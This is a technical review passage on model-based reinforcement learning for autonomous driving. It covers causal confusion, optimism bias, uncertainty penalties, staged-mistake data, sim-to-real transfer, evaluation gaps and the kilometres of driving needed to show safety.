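In the recordings, 98 per cent of merges succeed because drivers merged after somebody had made room. A model that learns that merging causes others to make room will predict the same success rate for a policy that always merges. If a successful merge scores 10 points, a conflict −50 and waiting 0, always merging averages about 9 points in the model but −11 in reality, where only about 65 per cent of those merges would succeed. A policy trained in the model will therefore learn to merge even when nobody has made room.

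Whether a model makes this mistake depends on what it receives as input. If it predicts one step at a time and the state shows that the car behind is already slowing, it can learn that merging is safe in that case and risky otherwise. It still makes the mistake if the human driver reacted to something the state leaves out, such as a flash of the headlights. The mistake also occurs if the model predicts everyone's movements over several seconds from the ego vehicle's complete plan, because the end of the plan reveals what the other driver did at the start.

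*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) recommends this second kind of prediction for planning, and describes it as predicting what another road user will do if the ego vehicle takes a certain action. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, object that such a model instead predicts what other drivers did when a driver was observed taking that action. In effect, it predicts how other drivers would behave if they knew the ego vehicle's plan in advance.

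Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the same point. The human-driven car is doing 8 m/s and the automated car 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first. The automated car then accelerates at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s, which would get it there in 1.75 seconds, while the human, at constant speed, would take 1.88. They compared the conditional prediction for this plan with simulations in which the automated car carried it out. The conditional prediction was that the human always gives way and the cars never collide, but in the simulations the human sometimes did not give way, or braked much later than predicted.

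The size of the effect in this example is not a good estimate of its size in real traffic, because Tang and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the human's acceleration. Its standard deviation was 4 m/s², more than twice the comfortable braking rate in their driver model. With noise this large, the conditional prediction can easily include the human slowing down early by chance. But the direction of the error doesn't depend on the noise, and they also found signs of the error in Trajectron++, a prediction model trained on real recordings. Its predictions for the first moments depended on what the ego vehicle would do later, which another driver could not have known.

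Testing on more recordings would not reveal the problem. The recorded ego drivers reacted to the cars around them, so their later movements contain information about what those cars did. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model that uses this information will always look more accurate on recorded data than one that correctly ignores it. Rahmani and colleagues list the validity of predictions under intervention among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation don't fully address.

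A model that assumed nobody reacts to the ego vehicle would avoid this optimism but often be too pessimistic. *Jev with Foresight* compared its world model with a constant-speed model, which assumes that every other car keeps its speed. When the ego vehicle was asked to stop, the constant-speed model predicted a rear-end collision in 36 per cent of decisions, against 9 per cent for the world model. The car stopped in 90 of 100 cases with the constant-speed model and in all 100 with the world model. Collision rates differed little, at 2.8 and 2.4 per cent.

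Confusing cause and effect can also make a safe action look dangerous. Qu and colleagues note that hard braking in driving data tends to occur when there is danger. A network trained to predict collisions from such data can therefore learn that braking makes a collision more likely.

### Counting on good luck

A policy can be too optimistic even when the model's predictions are right. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with two actions. The first leads to a reward of 10 or −10, and the second to 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The second action is better on average, 5 against 0. But a planner that searches for the best predicted sequence of actions and outcomes will pick the first, because it treats the reward of 10 as an outcome it can choose.

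In a car-following simulation, the leader braked hard at the last moment in half the trials and sped up in the other half, and the ego vehicle could not tell in advance which it would do. Trajectory Transformer, a model-based method that searches over actions and outcomes together, never crashed with its default settings but drove too cautiously. With a wider search it crashed in about 8 per cent of trials, because the search sometimes selected a predicted future in which both cars kept going at full speed.

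In CARLA, Trajectory Transformer completed 89 per cent of routes in an unfamiliar town, compared with 95 per cent for a policy that only imitated the same data. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism caused the difference, though they did not isolate the cause. When they used separate models for the ego vehicle's choices and the environment's responses, success rose to 96 per cent. IQL, a model-free method, reached 99 per cent.

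Model-free methods can be optimistic in this way too. Decision Transformer, for example, chooses actions that went with a given return in the data. When given the highest return in the data as its target, it crashed every time the leader braked. PETS is model-based but largely avoids the problem because it averages over possible outcomes.

### Whether fresh data corrects the errors

New data should in principle correct a model's overoptimistic errors. Henaff and colleagues explain that a policy that exploits such an error will visit the states where the prediction is too favourable. If it does so in the target environment, the true outcomes enter the training data and the next version of the model is more accurate there. This may be one reason Janner and colleagues found no such exploitation in their tests.

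The reply is strong when the target environment is a simulator. Think2Drive's world model learns from the policy's own driving in CARLA, where a crash wastes only computing time. On the road, correcting the model may require a real crash. In the merging example, ten forced merges would be enough to reveal the model's mistake, but on average 3.5 of them would end in a conflict. Rarer errors take longer to find. If an action that the model predicts is safe causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts, the policy will on average repeat it 10,000 times before the data contain one crash.

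When a safety driver intervenes, the data may not show the crash that the policy would have caused. If the safety driver brakes after the policy has forced its way into a gap, the recording shows a forced merge that ended safely. Unless the data mark the intervention, a model trained on them may predict that such merges are safer than they are. Even with a mark, nobody knows exactly what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked. Qu and colleagues suggest staging recoverable mistakes on a proving ground, which would supply some of the missing outcomes without putting the public at risk.

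With a fixed dataset, the model's error is never corrected, because the policy can visit the states the model overrates only inside the model. The model returns the same wrong prediction each time, so further training makes the policy rely on the error more. This was the situation in Henaff and colleagues' experiment, and the same applies within a training run to the frozen video models that Xiaomi and others use.

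Fresh data are also less effective at correcting pessimistic errors. If a model wrongly predicts that no driver will ever make room, the policy will learn not to merge, so its driving will provide few examples of merging that could correct the prediction.

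## Limiting how far the policy relies on the model

When developers cannot collect new data to correct a model, they can still limit how much the policy relies on the model's worst predictions. This requires estimating where the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the true outcome, usually by measuring how much several versions of the model disagree.

### Randomness and model uncertainty

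A prediction can be uncertain because traffic is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has too little data (epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty). Collecting more data reduces only model uncertainty.

A probabilistic ensemble can separate the two. If each of N networks predicts a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is:

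σ² = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the randomness the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose five networks predict the leader's speed one second ahead. On a busy road, all five predict 18 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, so the first term is 2.25 and the second is zero. On an icy road unlike anything in the data, each network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, but their means are 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 m/s, so the first term is 0.25 and the second is 2. The total is 2.25 in both cases, but more data would make the prediction more certain only on the icy road.

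Cautious model-based methods normally penalise only the disagreement between learned models, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains. If they also penalised randomness, the policy would avoid dense traffic even where the models describe it correctly. Randomness still affects the policy through the reward, because the car ahead brakes in some rollouts and a short gap then leads to a collision.

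The kind of uncertainty depends partly on the model's inputs. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that anything a model can't infer from its inputs has the same effect on its predictions as randomness. For example, if the state leaves out indicator lights, the model can't predict which cars are about to turn off, however many recordings it trains on.

Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Henaff and colleagues used a cheaper method called dropout, which switches off a random 10 per cent of the units in each layer of a single network. Running the network K times, with different units switched off each time, gives K slightly different predictions. Their measure of model uncertainty adds up the variances of all the output numbers:

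U(s, a) = Σⱼ Varₖ[ fₖ(s, a, z)ⱼ ]

Here fₖ is the network with the k-th set of units switched off, and z is a random code that represents the unpredictable part of what happens next. Every version of the network receives the same z, so the variance comes from differences between the versions rather than from randomness in the traffic.

### Shorter rollouts, penalties and worst cases

One use of the estimate is to shorten rollouts where the model is uncertain:

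k = k_base − ω · σ²(s)

The rollout from state s lasts k steps, and ω sets how strongly uncertainty shortens it. If k_base is 6 and ω is 2, the rollout lasts five steps when the variance is 0.5 and two steps when it is 2. MOReL, a stricter method from 2020, ends the rollout with a large penalty as soon as the networks disagree too much.

MOPO, another method from 2020, lets the rollout continue but subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

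r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is the estimated uncertainty and λ its weight. If the total penalty in a rollout is at least as large as the amount by which the model's errors inflate the return, the penalised return can't be higher than the true one. A policy with a high penalised return would then do well in the target environment. Singh (2026) interprets the penalty as a bound on the model's one-step error in the states the policy visits (*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*). The guarantee therefore depends on the uncertainty estimates being the right size, as well as ranking risky and safe predictions correctly.

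A planner can also score each plan with every model and choose the plan whose lowest score is highest:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 10 | 9 | −5 | 4.7 | −5 |
| Wait | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |

A planner that averages over the models, as PETS does, would merge, while a worst-case planner, which judges each plan by its lowest score from any model, would wait. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) applies the worst-case rule to driving with an ensemble of imitation models, which score plans by how well they match expert driving. One badly fitted model can dominate this rule, and if it gives every plan the same very low score, the planner has no basis for choosing between them. A softer version averages each plan's few lowest scores instead of using only the lowest.

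Shorter rollouts leave the reward unchanged, so the policy can still try unfamiliar actions in the target environment and collect new samples that improve the model. A penalty on the reward discourages those actions, so a penalty makes more sense when the policy can learn only from recordings.

### Steering past parked cars and pedestrians

In *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and Lv (2021) trained a policy in CARLA to steer along a one-way, two-lane road with three stationary cars and two randomly moving pedestrians. A conventional controller set the speed. The policy received a 64 by 64 pixel image, colour-coded by object type, and acted 20 times a second.

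Five networks predicted the next image, the car's heading and sideways motion, and the reward. As in MBPO, SAC learned from both real and predicted samples. Wu and colleagues gave each network's predictions a fixed spread, so only disagreement between the networks changed the rollout length. At the car's starting position, which appeared in every episode, the permitted length rose during training to at most six steps, or 0.3 seconds.

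This method reportedly improved learning efficiency by 42.8 per cent over SAC, measured by the number of episodes needed to reach SAC's final reward. For every 100 episodes SAC needed, the method needed about 57 if the figure is the reduction in episodes, or about 70 if it is the increase in progress per episode.

Two existing ways of using the same kind of model did worse than SAC alone, which uses no model. The first added predicted rollouts of a fixed length to SAC's training data. It ended slightly below SAC with five-step rollouts and did not improve its policy at all with ten-step rollouts. The second, value expansion, used ten predicted steps to calculate the critic's targets and also failed. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that built up over the rollouts and gave the critic unrealistic samples.

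Wu and colleagues also tested a much simpler precaution, which was to fix the rollout length. Their method learned faster than SAC with one-step rollouts, but did worse than SAC with longer ones. Adjusting the length to the uncertainty worked best, but part of the gain over SAC didn't depend on measuring uncertainty. They didn't compare their method with a model-free one that makes more updates per sample, such as REDQ, so it is unclear whether SAC needed a model to learn this much faster.

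The rule also has a weakness, because the program sets the rollout length from the uncertainty at the starting state and doesn't check the uncertainty again. If the policy steers towards a pedestrian on the second step and the networks' predictions begin to diverge, the rollout still continues to its planned length.

The model reduced the experience needed but did not lead to better driving. By the end of training, the policy drove about as well as SAC's on the training road and in two unfamiliar scenarios, and it still did when the researchers added random noise to the steering. On an empty straight road, the average deviation in sideways speed was 0.2501 for their policy and 0.2494 for SAC's.

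### Training only on highway recordings

Henaff and colleagues' policy had no target environment to practise in, only their learned model of highway traffic. As the previous section described, a policy trained there only to minimise the predicted driving cost never reached the end of the road. The successful version minimised:

Σ [ C(ŝₜ) + λ · U(ŝₜ) ]

C combines closeness to other cars with overlap with lane markings, U is the uncertainty from dropout, and λ was 0.5. Uncertainty normally grows along a rollout, so the program subtracts the average for recorded driving at the same rollout length, divides by the standard deviation, and sets negative results to zero. Ordinary driving therefore receives no extra penalty. Because U is differentiable, the program can also trace a high value back to an earlier action and adjust that action, such as a small steering movement that takes the car into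 an unfamiliar position a second later.

The table shows averages from their main comparison.

| What the policy learns to do | Model | Average distance (m) | Reached the end safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost | one predicted future | 11.9 | 0% |
| Minimise cost | several possible futures | 17.1 | 0% |
| Minimise cost and uncertainty | one predicted future | 162.4 | 69.1% |
| Minimise cost and uncertainty | several possible futures | 166.8 | 71.8% |
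| Minimise cost and uncertainty | several possible futures, with z-dropout | 171.2 | 74.8% |
| Follow recorded paths over many steps | one predicted future | 157.4 | 63.7% |
| Copy recorded actions one step at a time | none | 73.8 | 7.3% |

The penalty made the largest difference by far. But a policy that used the model only to learn to follow recorded paths succeeded almost as often, at 64 per cent, and minimising cost and uncertainty with the same model added only about five percentage points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from staying close to recorded driving over many steps, which the penalty also encourages.

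The last improvement, z-dropout, keeps the model's predictions sensitive to the policy's actions. During training, a network calculates the code z from the recorded next state, so that z can represent things the model could not have predicted. But the next state also shows where the ego vehicle went. If z contains this information, the model can predict accurately without using the steering command, and a policy trained in such a model would learn that steering has little effect. Z-dropout therefore replaces z with a random code some of the time, which forces the model to use the steering command.

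With z-dropout, success rose from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent, a small difference given the variation between the three training runs. The problem was clearer in a separate test. When policies were trained with codes calculated from recordings instead of random codes, success fell from 72 to 31 per cent with z-dropout and from 64 to 19 per cent without it. The codes from recordings probably contained some of the human driver's movements, which overrode the policy's own.

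*UMBRELLA* (2021), a planning method tested on the same recordings, concludes that modelling randomness is critical in driving because a model that makes a single prediction averages over several possible futures. Henaff and colleagues' results support a weaker claim. Representing several futures was useful, but a model with a single prediction still reached 69 per cent with the uncertainty penalty.

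Replayed traffic makes the absolute success rates in this test hard to interpret. Some failures might not have happened among drivers who could react. But replayed traffic also always leaves room along the path the recorded car took, which favours policies that drive like the people in the recordings, as the penalty encourages them to do.

### When the models agree and are wrong

All these methods assume that disagreement is high where the model's errors are large. *UNIQ* (2026) supports this assumption. It describes ensemble variance as a reliable proxy for uncertainty in regions missing from the training data, but notes that the scale of the variance differs from task to task.

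However, the networks train on largely the same data and can make the same mistake. In the earlier merging example, nearly all recorded merges succeeded because another driver had made room. If the state doesn't show who has made room, every network in an ensemble will predict that merging is safe. Collecting more recordings of the same kind would bring the networks' predictions closer together without making them more accurate.

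Similarly, if the recordings contain plenty of close following but no emergency stops, the networks will all predict that close following is safe, so an uncertainty penalty would not discourage it.

Khan and Šiljak measured a failure of this kind in a simulation of a robot pushing a block across a table. When they made the surface slippery, the model's error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement between its three networks fell by 23%. A change in lighting that had no effect on the block's motion raised disagreement by 13%. The networks had trained with a single level of friction, so they were unlikely to learn to estimate friction from the block's past motion. A driving model trained only on dry roads could fail in the same way, with every network predicting the same braking distance, far too short for a wet road.

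This result comes from one task and three lightly trained networks, and Khan and Šiljak don't claim that disagreement between networks fails in every kind of model. On the usual surface, disagreement was a fair guide to one-step errors, with a rank correlation of 0.56. After about 15 predicted steps the correlation had fallen to 0.22, so disagreement was least informative late in a rollout, where compounding errors are largest.

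*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that the correlation between disagreement and error also depends on the data. It was 0.68 when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. In reinforcement learning, a warning of model error is most useful when the policy tries unusual actions.

There is less evidence from real driving, but it supports the same conclusion. *Shifts* (2021) tested ensembles of up to five networks that predict vehicles' movements. The networks predicted less accurately in conditions unlike their training data, and their uncertainty scores were not particularly good at detecting those conditions.

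### Getting the size of the uncertainty right

Even if disagreement ranks errors correctly, it can badly underestimate their size. Singh tested a learned model of a four-legged walking robot. The model uses disagreement between five networks as a penalty. At 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6 per cent of the true values were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68 per cent expected if the uncertainty were correct.

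This was partly because the program averaged the five networks' predictions after each step and gave all of them that average as the next starting point, which removed the differences that would otherwise have built up. When each network continued from its own prediction, coverage rose to 33 per cent. The networks also share most of their layers, so their predictions can differ only because of the remaining layers.

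A larger λ can compensate for an uncertainty that is always too small by the same factor, but not if the factor changes during a rollout, as it did here. Singh didn't train a policy, so the effect of these errors on the robot's behaviour is unknown.

Conformal prediction measures the model's errors on recordings kept out of training, instead of relying on the ensemble's own estimate of them. For example, if 95 per cent of the gaps predicted one second ahead are at most 1.2 metres too long, the planner subtracts 1.2 metres from every such prediction. If the car drives in conditions like those in the recordings, about 95 per cent of the true gaps will be at least as long as the planner assumes.

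That guarantee holds only on average, so the remaining 5 per cent could include every emergency stop. It also weakens when conditions change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) extends the method to new conditions by generating data that resemble them. It leaves to future work the changes that occur when other road users react to the ego vehicle, and the merging example depends on those reactions.

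A car can also compare each prediction with what happens a moment later. In Khan and Šiljak's test, this one-step difference doubled on the slippery surface while disagreement fell. A car that slows less than predicted when it brakes could use the difference to detect a wet road. But the difference can be measured only after the car has acted, so it isn't available to a policy that trains entirely inside the model.

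### What caution costs

An uncertainty penalty can discourage the right action because that action is rare in the recorded data. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the model predicts a return of −5 for hard braking and −12 for gentle braking. Recorded drivers seldom braked hard, so the uncertainty is 10 for hard braking and 2 for gentle braking. With λ = 1, the penalised returns are −15 and −14, and the policy learns to brake gently. With λ = 0.5, the penalised returns are −10 and −13, and the policy learns to brake hard.

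The weight λ therefore has to be small enough to allow emergency braking but large enough to keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors. There may be no single value that does both. Tuning λ by driving in the target environment would require some of the samples that the model was supposed to save, and an ordinary test drive might not include an emergency.

Shortened rollouts can leave emergencies out of training. If the networks' predictions begin to diverge when the leader brakes hard, the rollout stops before the policy can learn how to respond. Ending the rollout with a fixed penalty doesn't teach the response either, because the penalty is the same whatever the policy would have done next. The policy may learn to avoid such situations, but another driver can still force it into one.

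A rollout may cover only a small part of an emergency. In Wu and colleagues' study, the six-step limit at the starting position covers 0.3 seconds, but stopping from 20 m/s can take five seconds. The critic has to estimate the rest, and its estimate may be poor without real samples of emergencies.

Caution can also make a policy timid, and a slow policy can obstruct traffic even if it looks safe in a model. Henaff and colleagues ran into timidity because of the driving cost itself, which requires a longer distance to other cars at higher speeds. The policy could therefore reduce the cost simply by slowing down. Early versions sometimes slowed excessively, then tried to speed up only when another car came close. The researchers prevented this by blocking the part of the gradient that rewarded slowing down.

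### Learning from staged mistakes

Another remedy is to create the emergencies that are missing from the data. For *SAFER*, Qu and colleagues collected 22 million steps in CARLA, about 610 hours of driving, with more than 30,000 collisions. The drivers included an expert PPO agent and 13 partly trained versions of a similar agent, often with random noise added to their actions.

The program also staged specific mistakes. In one, the car held its throttle steady when the expert would have braked for a hazard, but only if it would still have time to stop. In another, it stayed stationary when the expert would have moved off. The program recorded what the expert would have done at every step, so the data include both the result of a mistake and the way to recover from it.

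A world model trained on these data predicts the next 1.6 seconds for each possible plan. A separate network estimates the probability that a collision has happened by each of the 16 steps. The planner then calculates:

score = predicted return − 50 · average collision probability

A collision that is certain to happen at the fourth step counts in 13 of the 16 steps and subtracts about 41 points, while one at the last step subtracts about 3. Training also penalises the network for predicting a higher risk when the same plan includes harder braking, which counteracts the association between braking and danger in the data.

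This lowers the score only when the network predicts a collision, so it is not an uncertainty penalty. The planner doesn't penalise an unfamiliar manoeuvre that the network wrongly rates as safe. The protection depends on the staged data containing enough similar mistakes.

Qu and colleagues tested the system on 76 routes with three random seeds. The driving scores below are out of 100, and each row from the third onwards adds to the system above it.

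| System | Driving score | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Drives that ended because the car was stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert, no planning | 64.7 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 14.9% |
| Plans with the world model | 62.0 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0% |
| Adds the collision penalty | 70.2 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% |
| Adds 1 million steps of its own driving | 76.8 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% |
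| Adds 6.5 million steps aimed at pedestrians | 80.1 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0% |

Planning with the model did not improve the driving score until the researchers added the collision penalty. Training on the planner's own driving then reduced collisions further, but the score did not rise in the two towns where the system had never driven. Extra data about pedestrians made the system safer but more cautious, and the car got stuck more often. The final version still hit a vehicle or pedestrian about once every 5 km.

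The staged data may matter more than the special planner. DreamerV3, trained on the same recordings without the expert's labels, the collision penalty or any driving of its own, scored 82, which was not statistically significantly different from *SAFER*'s 80. It also hit fewer pedestrians (1.1 per 100 km). But Qu and colleagues didn't train either system on the same amount of data without the staged mistakes, so their results don't show how much the mistakes contributed.

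They also checked whether the collision network predicted crashes in advance. One second before recorded collisions, it put the probability of a crash above 50 per cent in at least 95 per cent of cases. Those collisions came from its training data, which made the test easier. In the test drives, the final system had 68 collisions while moving, and the network put the probability above 50 per cent before only about 4 per cent of those with vehicles and 5 per cent of those with pedestrians. The planner had already rejected most of the plans that the network rated as dangerous, so the remaining crashes were mostly ones the network had failed to predict.

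## Whether the policy still works on the road

A policy that drives well in CARLA or in a learned model can still fail in a real car, because the car responds differently to its controls, its sensors supply different inputs, and real drivers behave differently. A learned model can narrow this **transfer gap** only if its data come from the real car or from real traffic. Think2Drive's world model learned from CARLA, so at best it reproduces CARLA, including CARLA's errors.

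### The car, the sensors and the other drivers

**Vehicle dynamics** are the easiest part of the gap to narrow, because ordinary test drives supply the data. Developers can also train the policy on a range of possible cars instead of measuring the real one. Sisask and colleagues multiply every steering and acceleration command by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy can't observe. This prepares the policy for brakes that are 8 per cent weaker than expected, but not necessarily for brakes that are 30 per cent weaker.

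**Sensing** changes with every new arrangement of cameras. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran publicly released vehicle detectors on recordings from three other sets of cameras. On a vehicle with five cameras, one detector scored 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the correct calibration. The new cameras sat 0.2 to 0.3 metres higher than the ones used in its training, saw a wider field and recorded ten frames a second. Redrawing the images as the original cameras would have taken them raised the score to 0.200, and correcting for camera height raised it to 0.207. Updating the detector's memory every half second, as in its training, raised it to 0.420.

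The researchers also measured how the detector's errors affected simulated driving. A rule-based planner completed 71.4 per cent of events with the original detector, 79.9 per cent with the corrected one and 89.7 per cent with exact positions, so the corrections recovered less than half of the loss caused by detector errors. They used known camera positions and frame rates and did not involve retraining the detector. A video world model could also help by generating training images for the new cameras, but it would first need recordings that show the view from those cameras.

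Other road users are the hardest part of the road environment to model. A learned traffic model imitates recorded behaviour, and recordings don't show how people would respond to a policy that has never driven among them. For instance, if the policy leaves longer gaps than people do, other drivers may cut in more often. Only road trials can supply those data, so training in the model can't fully prepare the policy for these responses.

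### Learning on a real car

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a model-free policy to keep a two-seat electric car in its lane on 250 metres of private road. They trained it directly on the car with DDPG, using forward speed as the reward. The policy received the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The safety driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane while the onboard computer updated the policy.

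| Policy | Training episodes | Distance in training | Training time | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| DDPG with raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| DDPG with compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

An autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise an image in a short code, compressed the images. It doesn't predict what happens next, so the method is still model-free. Driving 196 metres at 10 km/h takes only about 70 seconds, and most of the 15 minutes was probably spent on updates and repositioning. Model-free learning therefore doesn't need millions of samples of real driving for a task this simple.

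The table gives the best result for each version and omits the preparation. Kendall and colleagues first used a simulator to choose the learning rates, the number of updates and other settings, then used most of them unchanged on the car. The task was also unusually forgiving. A car braking at 4 m/s² stops within a metre from 10 km/h but needs 50 metres from 72 km/h. When another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver ended the episode and the program discarded it, so the policy learned nothing about traffic. Kendall and colleagues also expect the reward to become less informative as the policy improves, because interventions become rarer.

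### From simulation to a small racing car

*Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2021) compared Dreamer with five model-free methods, including SAC and PPO, on small racing cars. The policies received 1,080 distance measurements from a laser scanner. In simulation, the model-free methods trained for 8 million steps, or 22 hours of driving at 100 steps a second, but completed a lap only on the easiest of three tracks. Dreamer learned to complete all three within 2 million steps. The researchers had tuned the settings of each model-free method, so this is fairly strong evidence about learning in that simulator.

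The evidence about transfer is much weaker, because Brunnbauer and colleagues report real-car results only for Dreamer. Its policy completed a lap in each direction of a real track, and another lap with two obstacles on the track. They don't say how many attempts this took. The test shows that a policy trained in a learned model can work on a physical car, but not that it transfers better than a model-free policy would.

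Dreamer's world model learned from the simulator, so it reduced the amount of simulated driving needed but could not correct the simulator's errors. To handle some of the differences between the simulator and the real car, the researchers repeated each action several times to allow for delays and smoothed the real car's steering commands to protect its motor. In simulation, a hand-programmed controller had lap times similar to Dreamer's and drove more steadily.

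Transfer often fails even on small robots at low speed. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) describes a finalist team that trained a lane-following policy with DDPG in simulation and, like most of the finalists, had difficulty getting its policy to work on the real robot. The paper does not establish whether reinforcement learning is more prone to this problem than other methods, but it reports that simple controllers calibrated on the real robot performed quite well.

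None of these experiments tested a policy in dense traffic at speed. *Beyond the Benchmark* didn't either, because only a detector ran in the vehicle's software and the planner never controlled the car. comma.ai has used policies from learned simulators on public roads, but in a driver-assistance system, where a person remains responsible for the driving.

### A better score and worse driving

Since road tests are expensive, developers often compare a policy's plans with recordings. In this open-loop test, the policy receives a recorded frame and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and a program scores the path. The next frame comes from the recording, whatever the policy proposed.

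Zhu, Qu and colleagues compared such scores with closed-loop results for one planner, using 90 four-second events from a 13.2 km drive through a city centre. In closed loop, OmniDreams generated the camera images, the planner replanned about twice a second, and other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

| Training of the planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
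| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitates local driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Or reinforcement learning in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Or reinforcement learning on recorded images with simulated motion | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. Its plans began on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car was going, which hardly affected the score for a complete four-second plan. But the car follows only the first half second of each plan before the planner replans from the higher speed. If each new plan added the same 0.70 m/s, seven plans would add almost 5 m/s.

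Collisions rose from 4 to about 11 out of 90 events, and part of that rise could be chance. The reversal didn't recur on NAVSIM, a public benchmark, where reinforcement learning on the open-loop score raised closed-loop success from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent. Training on an open-loop score therefore doesn't always make a planner worse, but a higher score is poor evidence that the planner drives better.

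The planner in the last row of the table was trained without generated video. The program kept the recorded images and updated only the car's motion based on the planner's decisions. It also rewarded the planner for starting at speeds typical of human drivers. Each rollout took 0.9 seconds to compute, compared with 17 seconds with the video model, and the success rates differ by only about two events. Over a few seconds close to the recorded path, realistic motion seems to matter more than generated images.

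### Models that can't make a turn

Turns show the weakness of recorded tests more clearly. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a recorded test, where they planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. In closed-loop driving, the six models passed 36 per cent of the turns on average, and the best result for any model in any simulator was 68 per cent. Replays of the human drivers passed 88 to 100 per cent. Other traffic was seldom the problem, as only about a tenth of the models' failures were at-fault collisions with another vehicle.

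NAVSIM tests a model only at or near positions that a human driver reached, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. To find out which mistakes matter, the researchers chose turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. Without correction, that angle takes a car 70 centimetres off its line within 10 metres. The rotation made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns, depending on the model, but only when the car pointed to one particular side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

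They then tried the opposite on 71 failed turns, rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error. This rescued 36 turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3. Many failures therefore came from small heading errors that the models didn't correct enough.

Training on the policy's own mistakes helped. Gao, Gao and colleagues started with openpilot's lane-keeping model, which isn't designed for turns at junctions, and trained it first on recordings. They then let it drive in one of the simulators, AlpaSim, and taught it to return to the human driver's line from each position it reached. Its pass rate there rose from 19 to 51 per cent with recordings and to 76 per cent after the closed-loop stage. It also improved in the two simulators where it hadn't trained. Deliberately pushing the car off its line was less useful. The policy learned to recover from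 the pushes, but it completed no more ordinary turns than a version trained for equally long without pushes. This is a reason to be cautious about substituting staged mistakes for the policy's own.

Closed-loop simulation is not a reliable measure of road driving either. The model WA-JEPA passed 68 per cent of turns in HUGSIM and 9 per cent in AlpaSim. Models whose developers had used one of the three simulators averaged 64 per cent in that simulator and 36 per cent in the other two. If results transfer this poorly between simulators, a high pass rate in one is weak evidence that a model can handle a real junction.

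### How many kilometres are enough

Road driving avoids the simulator's errors, but it takes a very long time to show that crashes are rare. If a policy crashes at an average rate of λ per kilometre, and crashes are independent, the probability of driving N km without one is e^(−λN). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

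Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. A policy has to drive 2.4 million km (3 × 800,000 km) without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes no more often than humans do. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day at an average of 40 km/h would need 60 days to cover that distance. One crash raises the requirement to about 3.8 million km.

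Even a safe policy could easily fail this test. A policy exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of covering 2.4 million km without a crash. The chance is 22 per cent for a policy that crashes half as often and 74 per cent for one that crashes a tenth as often.

The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. For San Francisco, Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 km, which would reduce the required distance to about 74,000 km. Safe driving on empty suburban roads doesn't show that a policy meets either standard in a city. If a safety driver is on board, some of the crash-free kilometres may be due to that driver.

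GIGAFLOW could simulate 2.4 million km for about $12, but simulated kilometres count only if the simulator produces the relevant crashes about as often as the road would. Suppose it reproduces a fraction c of the crashes that the policy would have on the road. After N simulated km without a crash, the limit on the real rate is:

λ ≤ 3/(cN)

If c is 0.1, ten times as much simulated driving makes up for it. If the simulator contains no drivers who look at their phones and brake late, c is zero for the crashes they cause, and no amount of simulated driving provides evidence about those crashes. Estimating c requires comparison with real crashes or near misses. c may be lower for a policy trained in the same simulator, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. A separate simulator is therefore better for testing, provided it doesn't share those errors.

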